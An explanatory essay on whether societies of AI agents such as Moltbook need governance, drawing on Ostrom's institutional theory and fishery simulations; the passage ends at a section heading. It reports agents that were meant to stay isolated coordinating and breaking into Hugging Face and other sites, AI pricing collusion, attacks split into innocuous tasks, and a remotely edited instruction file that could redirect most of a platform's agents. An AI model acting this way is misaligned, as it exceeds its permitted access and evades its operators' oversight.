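# Governing societies of AI agents: whether they need it, and whether agents or humans should set the rules

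## What an AI agent society is and what governing it involves

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions as well as answering questions. The model usually works in a loop, in which it reads the state of the task, picks a tool such as a web browser or a code interpreter, looks at the result and chooses the next step. Each agent normally has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and is accountable for what it does. An agent society is a lasting population of agents that interact under some shared rules or on a shared platform. Governing one means setting its purposes, writing its rules, monitoring conduct, enforcing the rules and changing them. Humans can do this work, and in principle the agents can too.

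### Three populations of 2026

The largest public example is Moltbook, a discussion site laid out like Reddit on which every participant is an AI agent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents, but far fewer take part. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found more than four million posts from about 185,000 active agents (*Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, 2026). Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues crawled the site for 40 days from late January and counted 120,811 agents that had posted, across 5,400 communities (*Form Without Function*, 2026). Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 (Reuters, *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook*, 2026). In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted billions of the company's Muse agents working together in one network (Yildirim, *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online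 Network Of AI Agents*, 2026).

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working continuously on its user's machine. To join, the user installs a text file that tells the agent to visit Moltbook's server every 30 minutes, fetch a second file and follow its instructions, which are to read the feed and perhaps comment or post. Whoever edits the second file can therefore redirect most of Moltbook's agents within an hour.

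Marketplaces are a second kind of agent society. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports that by February 2026 one directory listed more than 50 active sites for agents, including professional networks and token economies. Another service, RentAHuman, let agents hire people for physical tasks. Researchers know less about how agents trade in the open than about how they trade in simulations, many of which have only two agents. The third kind is the large team inside a laboratory. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation that were meant to work in isolation but began to coordinate in July 2026.

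Some researchers would not call any of the three a society. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions. First, each agent must have an objective it can pursue even against the others or the system. A software team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer fails this condition because its members exist only to serve one common goal. Second, the agents must share rules, which excludes agents that meet by chance on the open internet. Third, they must make their own decisions. Trading programs that execute fixed strategies don't, and Lee and colleagues would call a market full of them a society of the firms that run them. Fourth, there must be enough agents, interacting for long enough, to produce patterns that no one could infer from the individual members. Two or three agents haggling over a price are too few. By this test, no true agent society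 exists yet. Moltbook comes close in scale, but its public record does not show how far users steer their agents' posts.

These conditions are useful for a science of agent societies but somewhat too strict for governance, because questions about who writes and enforces the rules arise well before a population meets all four. Having the same employer also does not guarantee that agents share a single goal. OpenAI's agents all worked on the company's evaluations, but by Törnberg's account they still developed shared aims outside their assigned tasks. The looser definition, a lasting population under shared rules or on a shared platform, includes such cases.

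### Five jobs, each with its own answer

Most of the vocabulary here comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. An institution, in her now-standard sense, is a lasting set of rules and roles that shapes how individual actions become collective outcomes. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, defined it more exactly as the working rules that determine who may decide, what they may do, what procedure they must follow, what information they must share and what payoff each person receives. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, writes that governance "determines who can do what to whom, and on whose authority." He also stresses that governance does not require a government, since companies, associations and the members of a group can all do parts of it.

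Governance divides into five jobs, and agents in the population or parties outside it can do each one. Asking who should do each job is therefore more precise than asking whether agents should govern themselves.

| Job | What it settles | If agents do it | If humans or their machinery do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting purposes | What the population is for and which risks are acceptable | Agents agree on common goals | Operators or a platform company state the goals |
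| Writing rules | What members may, must and must not do | Agents vote for a quota | A company publishes a rules file |
| Watching | Who kept the rules | Agents report one another | Software logs every action |
| Enforcing | What follows a breach | Agents refuse to deal with the offender | A server blocks the action or suspends the account |
| Changing rules | Who may amend them, and how | Agents amend by vote | The company issues a new version |

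Self-governance means that the agents do some or all of these jobs. External governance means that humans do them, or machinery that humans set up and control. A society can combine the two. For example, agents might vote for a limit on their use of a shared computer, and the computer's owner might enforce it by programming the machine to refuse any request above the limit. Human communities also divide the jobs between insiders and outsiders. Ostrom observed that the people under a rule may enforce it themselves, hire guards, rely on outsiders or combine these.

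Moltbook has a weak form of the reverse mixture. The company writes both the purposes ("communities need participation to thrive") and the rules into its files. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced six changes to those files in the 40 days they studied, all made by the company. But the company largely leaves it to the agents to judge quality. They can vote posts and comments up or down, and the company uses the files to encourage them to correct wrong posts. The agents did little of this judging, and only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote. According to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, some communities also have owners and moderators who are supposed to uphold local standards.

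External governance also does not require a human in every decision. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play rival firms choosing how much to produce, and wrote a public document that listed the permitted states of the market, the penalties and the ways back to good standing. One program turned market data into cases, and another applied penalties, but only those in the document. No human judged a case, yet all five jobs lay outside the population of firms because the researchers had designed the whole system and the firms could not alter it. Governance is also external when a company has an AI model read other agents' logs, because the company controls the job. It would be a different arrangement if the watched agents could persuade or replace the AI watcher.

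### How governance differs from training

Developers already try to train each model to behave well before they release it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, people rate a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards answers that people rate highly. Because this training shapes how a single model tends to behave wherever it is used, it is neither self-governance nor external governance of a population.

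Governance changes the situation in which agents act. In *Institutional AI*, a theoretical companion to the market experiment, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) describe it as a matter of roles, incentives, what others can observe and who must answer for what, all of which can be adjusted while the agents run. They want it partly because a single model may pick up goals its developers never intended and override its safety training to pursue them, and partly because agents that each behave acceptably alone may settle on a harmful pattern together. In simulated markets, agents doing their assigned job of earning a profit have divided the products among themselves at buyers' expense, without being told to collude.

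The two approaches overlap. Ostrom included internal norms, alongside expected costs and benefits, in what moves a person to act, and a well-trained model presumably has something similar. Such norms make governance cheaper because a community can spend less on guards when few people will break a promise. But they cannot replace governance entirely, if only because someone still has to decide how much of a shared budget each of a thousand honest agents may spend.

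### Free-riding and shared stocks

The budget is what Ostrom called a common-pool resource, a shared stock that shrinks as people use it and that is hard to keep people from using. Fisheries are the usual example. Each crew keeps all of its extra catch but bears only a small part of the damage to the stock, so crews that act independently tend to overfish. Moltbook's supply of comments behaves a little like this. In early February the company shortened the interval between agents' visits from a few hours to 30 minutes. The number of posts rose sharply, and the share of posts that drew any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%.

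Free-riding is the related habit of enjoying a common benefit while leaving the cost to others. It undermines the obvious remedy, which is to agree on a limit. Ostrom set out the difficulty as a choice that each user faces again and again after the agreement. Let *C* be the return from complying, *B* the usually higher return from a breach, and *S* the sanction, meaning the penalty that follows a breach once someone has detected it. Complying pays only if

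*C* > *B* − *S*.

If others catch only a fraction *p* of breaches, the expected penalty shrinks to *pS* and the condition becomes *C* > *B* − *pS*. Deterrence, the discouraging of violations through the prospect of a sanction, therefore depends on both monitoring and punishment. Both take effort, and members benefit even when others do the work, so they can free-ride on enforcement as they did on the stock. On the standard theory, the scheme then unravels, because promises aren't credible without monitoring and nobody has a reason to propose rules without credible promises. Ostrom wrote her book because some communities had enforced their own rules anyway, a few of them for centuries, and she drew her design principles for lasting institutions from them.

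### A norm, a rule and an "or else"

*A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) distinguishes rules from weaker kinds of guidance by breaking statements into up to five parts: whom the statement covers; whether it permits, requires or forbids something; which action it concerns; under what conditions it applies; and what happens if someone doesn't comply. For example, a limit that Moltbook introduced in February, "New agents must not post more than three times in their first 24 hours", has the first four parts, so it is a norm. Adding "or else the platform will suspend the account" would make it a rule. A statement with neither the penalty nor the "must not", such as "new agents post about three times a day", describes a shared strategy, which people follow because it suits them.

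A rule's "or else" must specify who imposes the penalty. McGinnis explains that general disapproval, however painful, does not qualify because no one holds the position of imposing it. Another rule or norm must then guide the enforcer's own conduct, which is one reason enforcement so quickly raises questions about who oversees the enforcers. Ostrom added that something should be called a rule only if most of those under it know of it and expect others to watch for breaches and punish them, and much of what is written in a rules file fails that test.

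The scheme doesn't cover prevention. If the server refuses a fourth post, the agent can't break the limit, so there is nothing to punish and the agent's opinion of the limit doesn't matter. Zerhoudi and colleagues draw roughly this distinction among Moltbook's changes and conclude that hard constraints worked while soft guidance did not. After Moltbook limited newcomers, new agents' average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect for weeks.

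The distinction is less clear than the conclusion suggests. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, above the supposed maximum of three, so either the barrier did not fully hold or the researchers defined the first day differently from the platform. The largest site-wide drop in posting, 48%, followed a redesign of the instructions that told agents not to post merely because time had passed, with no penalty for doing so. The same redesign explicitly told agents to upvote, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, on four days of data. The agents seem to have responded to some of their instructions and not to the rest, which is different from obeying a rule for fear of a penalty.

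### Rules about rules

Every rule sits within other rules that determine how it can be changed. Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily conduct, such as where a fisher may set nets, who checks the catch and what the fine is. Collective-choice rules govern how operational rules are made, for instance by a majority vote of boat owners at a yearly meeting. Constitutional rules determine who may take part in that meeting and who may change its procedure. Rules usually become harder and more expensive to change at each level from operational to constitutional. Ostrom saw a benefit in this, since people can plan around stable rules.

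Watching and enforcing take place at the operational level, while writing and changing ordinary rules take place at the collective-choice level. Rules at the constitutional level determine who does each of these jobs, so they determine whether the society governs itself or is governed externally. On Moltbook, the three-post limit is an operational rule. The collective-choice rule behind it is that the company can edit the files when it sees fit, a right that passed to Meta when it bought the company. The agents have no say at the collective-choice or constitutional level. Ostrom described people in that position as "stuck in a single-tier world," where they can only choose strategies within limits that others have set.

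Törnberg wants humans to keep authority over collective purposes and acceptable risks, and to be accountable to the people affected by how they use it, while agents decide how to pursue those purposes. Under such a constitution, agents could write their own quotas but could not change the purposes the quotas serve. Whether this counts as self-governance depends on whether one is looking at the quotas or the purposes.

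### From social laws to emergent norms

Computer scientists took up these problems long before language models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace the work to the "social laws" of Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz. In 1995, they proposed that a designer impose constraints on all agents in advance to prevent collisions and other bad outcomes, while otherwise leaving each agent free to choose its actions. For example, a law might require every robot to keep to the right in a corridor. The robots do not need to negotiate each time they meet, and each still chooses its own destination.

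The field of normative multi-agent systems grew from this idea. Its researchers represented norms explicitly, so that an agent could reason about a norm and perhaps decide to break it. They also separated three things that the social laws had combined: regimentation, which makes a forbidden act impossible; enforcement, which means detecting and punishing violations; and the revision of norms that have failed. From about 2001, electronic institutions turned the theory into working software. The designer specified the roles, the messages each role could send and the order of the stages, much as an auction house fixes who may bid and when. The software then held every participant to this protocol, whatever the participant's internal workings. Detecting violations remained difficult, because no monitor sees everything in an open system.

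All of this work concerns rules designed from above. A second line of research studied how norms arise from below, when agents that meet repeatedly learn from one another and settle on common ways of behaving. Designed rules and emergent norms can coexist in one population, and Törnberg warns that informal practice may drift away from the formal rules.

The Moltbook studies disagree on whether today's agents produce and uphold their own norms. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents through the site's first weeks and report that the agents converged on the norms of particular communities and actively enforced them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of enforcement in data that extended into March. Downvotes were nearly absent, and their classifier detected conflict in only 0.01% of the relations between comments and posts, which suggests that open criticism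 was rare too. Agents may well imitate a community's style without policing it. If Feng and colleagues are right about the policing, it is still informal pressure, a norm in Crawford and Ostrom's sense, because nobody is responsible for imposing the "or else", the penalty for a violation.

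## Whether such societies need governance at all

Moltbook's agents seldom police one another, and the site still runs. A population whose members only write posts can perhaps do without policing. The case for governance begins when agents have conflicting goals or share a resource that can run out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the resulting failures into three types, according to whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

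### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same thing. Hammond's team produced it by training one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian rules. Each rule works among drivers who share it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated traffic scenes. Copies without this training failed in only 2.

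Conflict covers any case in which agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing all count. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The assistant does what its user wants, but if thousands of people have one, nobody can find a table. Training agents to be loyal does not remove this kind of failure, because loyal agents act on their owners' conflicting interests. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, has warned of similar trouble between agents in government services and military operations, even if each agent behaves well on its own.

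Collusion is cooperation at someone else's expense. In 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing programs that were far simpler than today's agents. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, which suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

Waiting for better models is a reasonable answer to miscoordination, but not to conflict or collusion. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in both the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively.

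Populations of agents can also fail in ways that depend little on the agents' goals. One is that individually harmless actions can combine to cause harm. An agent that would refuse to plan an attack may still explain a system's architecture, interpret its logs or adapt existing code, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists each of these as permissible on its own. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, report that agents deemed safe have carried out cyberattacks by dividing them into innocuous-looking tasks. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which simple systems inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of its members has.

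Errors are the other problem, because one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Five reviewers who each miss one flaw in ten will all miss the same flaw once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they are copies with identical blind spots. Real copies fall somewhere in between, and researchers have little data on where. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work that connects AI safety with AI ethics, found only six papers on whether the safety of single systems carries over to groups. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that governance has to target the interacting system, because many of its failures cannot be divided among the individual agents.

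### A fishery with five agents

GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*, shows a conflict of this kind in miniature. Five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately chooses its catch. The simulation then makes all the catches public, the agents talk freely, and the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100. If *h* is the stock before fishing and *c* the total catch, the next month's stock is

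min(100, 2(*h* − *c*)).

The game lasts 12 months, and the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. If the five agents each take 10 tons from a stock of 100, the remaining 50 doubles back to 100, so they can repeat that catch indefinitely. If they each take 14 tons, the remaining 30 doubles to only 60, which is too little for a second catch of 70.

An agent can still gain by overfishing. Suppose that one agent takes 20 tons while the other four take 10 each. The lake recovers to only 80 tons, and to refill it the group must cut the next total catch to 30, or 6 tons each. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons instead of 20. The others catch 16 each, and the group catches 10 tons less in total. If all five had taken 20, the lake would have been empty in the first month.

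Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models of the time, and most never survived the year. GPT-4o agents did best, surviving in 53.3% of runs. That figure combines three settings with the same mathematics, though others often quote it as the fishery result. GPT-4o agents survived all five runs in the fishery, but only one of five with a shared sheep pasture and two of five with a river polluted by factories. The researchers suspect that the fishery was easier because agents had to track only one quantity.

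The researchers attributed most of the failures to poor foresight. When they added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, survival increased by four months on average. They presented this as "what if everybody did that?" moral reasoning. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable catch, so part of the benefit may have come from not having to calculate it.

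A year later, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery simulation with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again lasted the full year, as did DeepSeek-V3, while the weaker models collapsed within two months. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini each took 20 tons at once and emptied the lake. When the team recast the game as a shared house in which residents had to clear away rubbish, GPT-4o-mini and most of the other failing models succeeded. Because the mathematics was the same in both versions, a model's success with one description of a problem is weak evidence that it will show restraint in general.

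Experiments with newer models have not settled whether such societies need governance. Rehm (2026) ran a harder fishery game in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini but not the strongest models of 2026. Each agent needed 7 tons of fish a month to stay in the game, which the full lake could easily supply. The whole community survived the year in 52.5% of runs without laws and in 75% of runs with laws that the agents wrote themselves. This gain is only suggestive, because it loses statistical significance when Rehm corrects for the experiment's six comparisons.

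Even the "ungoverned" fishery had some governance. The simulation published every agent's catch and gave the agents a monthly meeting, so the researchers had already provided the monitoring. Removing only the meeting raised overuse by about 22%. Agents with different owners on an open network would have to set up such arrangements themselves or get them from someone else.

### If every agent behaved well

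The fishery also supports doubts that governance is necessary. GPT-4o kept the fish from running out without a quota or fine, once it could foresee the effects of overfishing. On this view, it makes more sense to work on alignment, meaning training that makes an agent reliably act as its developers and users intend, because good training stays with the model wherever it is used, while someone has to watch for breaches of a rule in each new place. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes the prevailing assumption in AI safety research as the belief that a system inherits the good properties of its members, and rejects it.

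Real populations will be mixed, though, and mixed groups did badly in Curvo and colleagues' fishery. With four copies of DeepSeek-V3 and one GPT-4o-mini, the fishery could last the year. With two GPT-4o-minis among the five, only one run in three lasted, and with three, every run collapsed in the first month. With four copies of GPT-4-turbo and one GPT-4o-mini, the fishery collapsed after less than four months on average. GPT-4o-mini was careless rather than hostile, and typically agreed to take 10 tons as soon as the others explained the problem. But the first catch came before the first conversation, so by then it had already taken too much. A limit that applied from the start would have helped.

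Piatti and colleagues also added a hostile newcomer to a group of four experienced GPT-4o agents, telling it that it wanted only money and did not care whether any fish remained. The fishery survived in every run, sometimes because the residents talked the newcomer into restraint, but the pasture and the river collapsed in every run.

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Bariach and Law (2026) explain why a few such agents may matter more over time. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a radio warning of whales. Ninety turn back, some out of compassion and some for fear of a fine. The other ten keep fishing and return with full holds. They then ask how many boats will turn back next time. Bariach and Law argue that agents are heading for the same predicament, but with no authority to enforce rules. They call this a "digital state of nature", after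 the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common power over them would live in constant strife. They still want developers to train safe agents, and expect safer agents to make the environment safer.

The parable of the boats applies only if good conduct puts an agent at a disadvantage and those who lose out change their behavior. Both conditions seem easy to meet among commercial agents. The population can get worse even if no aligned agent becomes greedy, because owners can replace aligned agents with ones that earn more.

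*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* gathers several studies that bear on whether a society would need governance even if every agent in it were well aligned. One study compared single agents with organisations of agents, using models trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The organisations were better at reaching business goals but worse on ethical criteria. In another, changing the order in which agents spoke substantially altered the group's decisions, although the models and their instructions stayed the same. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* reports similar changes and attributes them to agents reading what earlier speakers have said. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) attributes collective misalignment to the influence of other agents' opinions, and uses methods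 from physics to predict when a population will reach a tipping point.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* concedes that none of these studies showed their agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so a defender of alignment can answer that better-aligned agents would have done better. But if an aligned agent serves its owner, agents of rival owners will still clash. If it serves everyone, someone must have decided how much each owner's interests count, and that decision is the first job of governance, setting purposes. Good training makes the other jobs easier but can't replace this one.

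### Existing law and the July incident

A second group of doubters thinks governance is already in place. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask, "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" They are writing about alarm over AI in general, but their argument easily applies to populations of agents. Every agent has an operator, and contract, injury and competition law binds operators whether they act through employees or software. New institutions would then duplicate courts that already work reasonably well.

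This is partly right. A legal article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) examines how American courts use foreseeability, roughly whether a defendant could have expected the harm, when an autonomous agent injures someone. It recommends keeping much of the law as it is, but urgently changing how courts decide duty, which is whether the defendant owed the injured person any care at all. Courts would apply clear categories instead of examining the facts afresh in each case.

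Injury law is easier to apply when one agent harms one person than when nobody in particular caused the harm. In the fishery, an agent that takes 14 tons breaks no law, because there is no quota, and no agent empties the lake alone. Hammond and colleagues add that competition law may not yet forbid some forms of collusion between AI systems. Courts also mostly act after the damage is done. Operators who fear a lawsuit may take more care beforehand, but only if they can foresee what their agents will do among other agents. Existing law is itself external governance, so those who defend relying on it are objecting only to new rules.

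Some security specialists see nothing new in the July 2026 incident, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* contrasts their reading with talk of a machine civilisation. They regard the incident as an ordinary security failure involving poorly contained software, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. If they are right, the remedy is better security, a form of prevention that someone outside the population of agents has to design and maintain. That prevention is worth having whether or not the agents form a civilisation.

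### Order without a planner

Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* applies the economist Friedrich Hayek's classic argument against central planning to an economy of agents. Hayek argued that knowledge of what people need and what things cost is scattered among individuals in incomplete and contradictory pieces, so markets, which let each person act on a piece, do better than a central plan. An agent that has handled someone's purchases for a year has information about that person that no regulator could collect. The essay therefore treats the choice as one between planning from within the economy and planning from outside it.

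Recent software projects lend this some support. *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I* describes how the company Cursor ran 2,000 agents for a week to build a web browser, and how Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. Anthropic's agents had no managers. A simple loop started an agent, let it work until it stopped, and then started another. The writer had expected agents to need humanlike roles, and admits drawing the wrong conclusion when they failed to keep them.

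But such projects are the easiest case. All the agents work for one owner on one goal, and the result is simple to check. Anthropic's compiler, for example, can be tested by whether it builds a working copy of the Linux operating system. Where those conditions hold, a loop and a test may be all the governance a population needs. They do not hold in a market with many owners, where Hayek's argument also requires prices that reflect the harm each action does to other people. GovSim's fish have no price, so an agent that takes 20 tons is not charged for preventing the stock from recovering, and competition rewards it for the damage. Hayek relied on general rules of property and contract to make markets work. Cosmos Institute's *Of Swarms and Sand Gods* seems closer to this part of his thinking. It points to the rules, norms and incentives by which people cope with one another, and expects agents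 to have many owners, not all of them good actors.

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, who work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this field, compare trusting spontaneous order to expecting thousands of unregulated ships to organise safe shipping lanes. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because captains all want to avoid collisions, and a convention that suits everyone can arise without an authority. Overfishing or dumping waste would have been a better example, because a ship can gain from either at others' expense.

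### What governing costs

Rules also have drawbacks, which advocates of governance tend to pass over. A human reviewer would need a day to approve a negotiation that agents can complete in minutes, and much of the agents' value lies in their speed. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of large agent systems, such as robustness and wider access to AI. Their report can therefore show that the risks are real, but not that any particular rule does more good than harm.

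Governance also does not reliably help. When Rehm shrank the lake until it could no longer feed all five agents, communities that could pass laws were not significantly more likely to survive intact than those that could not. Even with plenty of fish, one of the eight models did worse with lawmaking than without. A bad or late rule can leave a population no better off, despite the time it spent deliberating.

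Another danger is capture, in which rule-makers serve themselves. A platform company might write admission rules that exclude its competitors' agents. But going without formal governance would not protect anyone from that company. Moltbook's owner, for example, can redirect the site's agents without a regulator's help. Capture is a reason to limit rule-makers' power and let others inspect their work, which requires more rules at the constitutional level.

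One objection to writing rules now is that they may fix today's mistakes in place, since nobody yet knows what mature agent societies will look like. This objection has some force against treaties and statutes but much less against a platform's operational rules, which its owner can rewrite at will. Waiting can also entrench current approaches. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) finds that the risk frameworks AI companies use now may not foresee what happens when agents interact, because they concentrate on the dangerous abilities of models. It may be more useful to ask when to begin governing than whether to govern at all. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026) takes up this question and looks for lessons in financial markets, autonomous vehicles and legal systems.

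### Outlawing large swarms

Some people who accept that agent populations are dangerous would rather forbid them than govern them. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) wants to outlaw large swarms of agents working at once. Davenport, who has co-written a book about agents, doesn't oppose them in general, but he thinks they behave well only with a human in the loop, and that one person or team can follow "perhaps fewer than ten" of them. The agents in the July incident exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and Davenport lists further break-ins by OpenAI's agents at a code-sharing site, a German programming site and Australian government websites.

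Davenport's argument is strongest on monitoring. He cites a Google DeepMind paper that draws on Ostrom and treats ease of monitoring as the most important factor in common governance. According to the paper, agents may be able to monitor one another, but nobody has worked out how, and Davenport doesn't want to wait for a method. In Ostrom's terms, he expects the chance of detecting violations to fall towards zero as a swarm grows, at which point no penalty deters much and only prevention is left.

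Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users give up control, whatever the number of agents. Their principle would prohibit a single agent that answers to nobody, which Davenport's would allow. Davenport's would prohibit a thousand agents that each ask a person before acting, while theirs would allow them if there were enough people to answer.

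A limit on the number of agents is a poor way to prevent several of the failures described above, because five agents are enough to empty a lake and two sellers are enough to collude. A user who runs one agent on Moltbook has not launched a swarm, so a ban would have to apply to the platform or to whichever agent exceeded the limit. In the July incident, OpenAI meant its agents to work separately and was nominally running about 1,200 individual tests. A law against swarms would have covered this only if it forbade running many agents at once even in isolation, which would rule out a good deal of routine testing. If the law instead covered only agents that communicate, someone would have to monitor their communication, and Davenport proposed a ban because such monitoring is difficult.

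A limit would also prevent valuable work. Davenport himself reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. He calls this impressive, although OpenAI could not rule out that the agents had seen the private data of a researcher who was close to a solution. Cursor's browser would have been illegal, and so would Anthropic's compiler if the limit were ten. Like the ten boats that kept fishing, criminals would have less reason to comply than the companies that now defend against them. Davenport says criminals already direct swarms against their targets.

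Capping the number of agents makes more sense in particular settings. For example, a laboratory that tests agents on breaking into computers could run only as many at once as its staff and software can follow, and raise the limit as its monitoring improves. It would still have to decide who sets the limit and who checks that the staff keep to it.

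## Rules and leaders that arise without design

People outside the population set a platform's posting rules and any limit on the number of agents. Agents can also end up with rules that nobody wrote and leaders nobody appointed. The simplest case is a convention, an arbitrary practice that people follow because others do, such as driving on the right.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) produced conventions among AI agents by having them play a naming game that researchers had earlier run with people. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each pick one of ten letters as a name. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they differ. An agent sees its own score and both players' choices from its last five encounters. The prompt does not mention a population, and agents earn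 nothing for agreement across the whole group.

At first, most pairs failed to match. Then one letter got slightly ahead, agents that matched on it kept using it, and it soon spread through the population. With three of the four models, the whole population used a single letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Populations of 200 agreed about as quickly, and populations choosing among 26 letters also reached agreement.

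The researchers designed the game and its payoffs, but not the agreement across the population or the letter the agents settled on. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, the result is a shared strategy and not yet a norm. Nobody has to watch for deviation, because an agent that deviates loses 50 points.

### A bias that no member has

Some letters won far more often than others, although all ten work equally well. Individual agents' preferences sometimes explain this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A from the start, and A became the convention. But populations also favoured particular letters when their individual members had no such preference. Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to Q and M and asked Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories to choose 10,000 times. The agents picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split,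 but populations of the same agents still settled on M more often than Q.

The bias comes from how agents react to their histories. After one encounter, an agent that matched almost always repeats its letter and an agent that failed almost always switches, which favours neither letter. A preference for M appears after two failures. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M returns to M 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the same history but with the letters swapped returns to Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third encounter the overall chance of choosing M is about 56%, and every match on M makes further matches on it more likely. Testing single agents with empty memories would not reveal this bias, but testing them with every possible history could.

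In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how four models choose between two words after each possible history, then used the records to simulate populations too large to run directly. They used word pairs on which models are prone to bias, such as *her* and *his*. Groups of 24 sometimes amplified their members' preference, sometimes developed a preference that the members lacked, and sometimes reversed their members' preference. For example, a single Llama agent leans towards *straight* over *gay*, but groups of six or more lean the other way.

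Size matters because chance matters less in a large group. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. In a very large population the shares change at the rate

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term subtracts agents that leave state *k* as they acquire new memories, and the double sum adds agents that enter it. The equation has no randomness, so the starting shares and the model's tendencies determine the outcome. In a small group, early luck can lead the agents to settle on the weaker word. Above a certain size, any population that reaches agreement settles on the same word every time. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the word pair.

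*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* reports something similar for opinions. Across groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed level or grew slightly with group size, so large groups are probably at least as prone to collective misalignment as small ones. An operator who tests a few dozen agents may therefore see a convention that the full population would not adopt.

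A few stubborn agents can also overturn an established convention. Ashery and colleagues let populations settle on one letter and then added agents that always played the other. The share of these agents needed to flip the population ranged from 2% with one model to 67% with another, and it was larger when the established letter was the one the population favoured anyway. A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of 25%. With some models, anyone who can add a small number of agents to a population can therefore choose its convention, even if the original one arose without design.

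The naming game leaves out most of what makes governance difficult. Its agents all came from one model, met at random and shared the goal of choosing the same name. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents faced harder choices because each had its own task.

### Twelve hundred agents find one another

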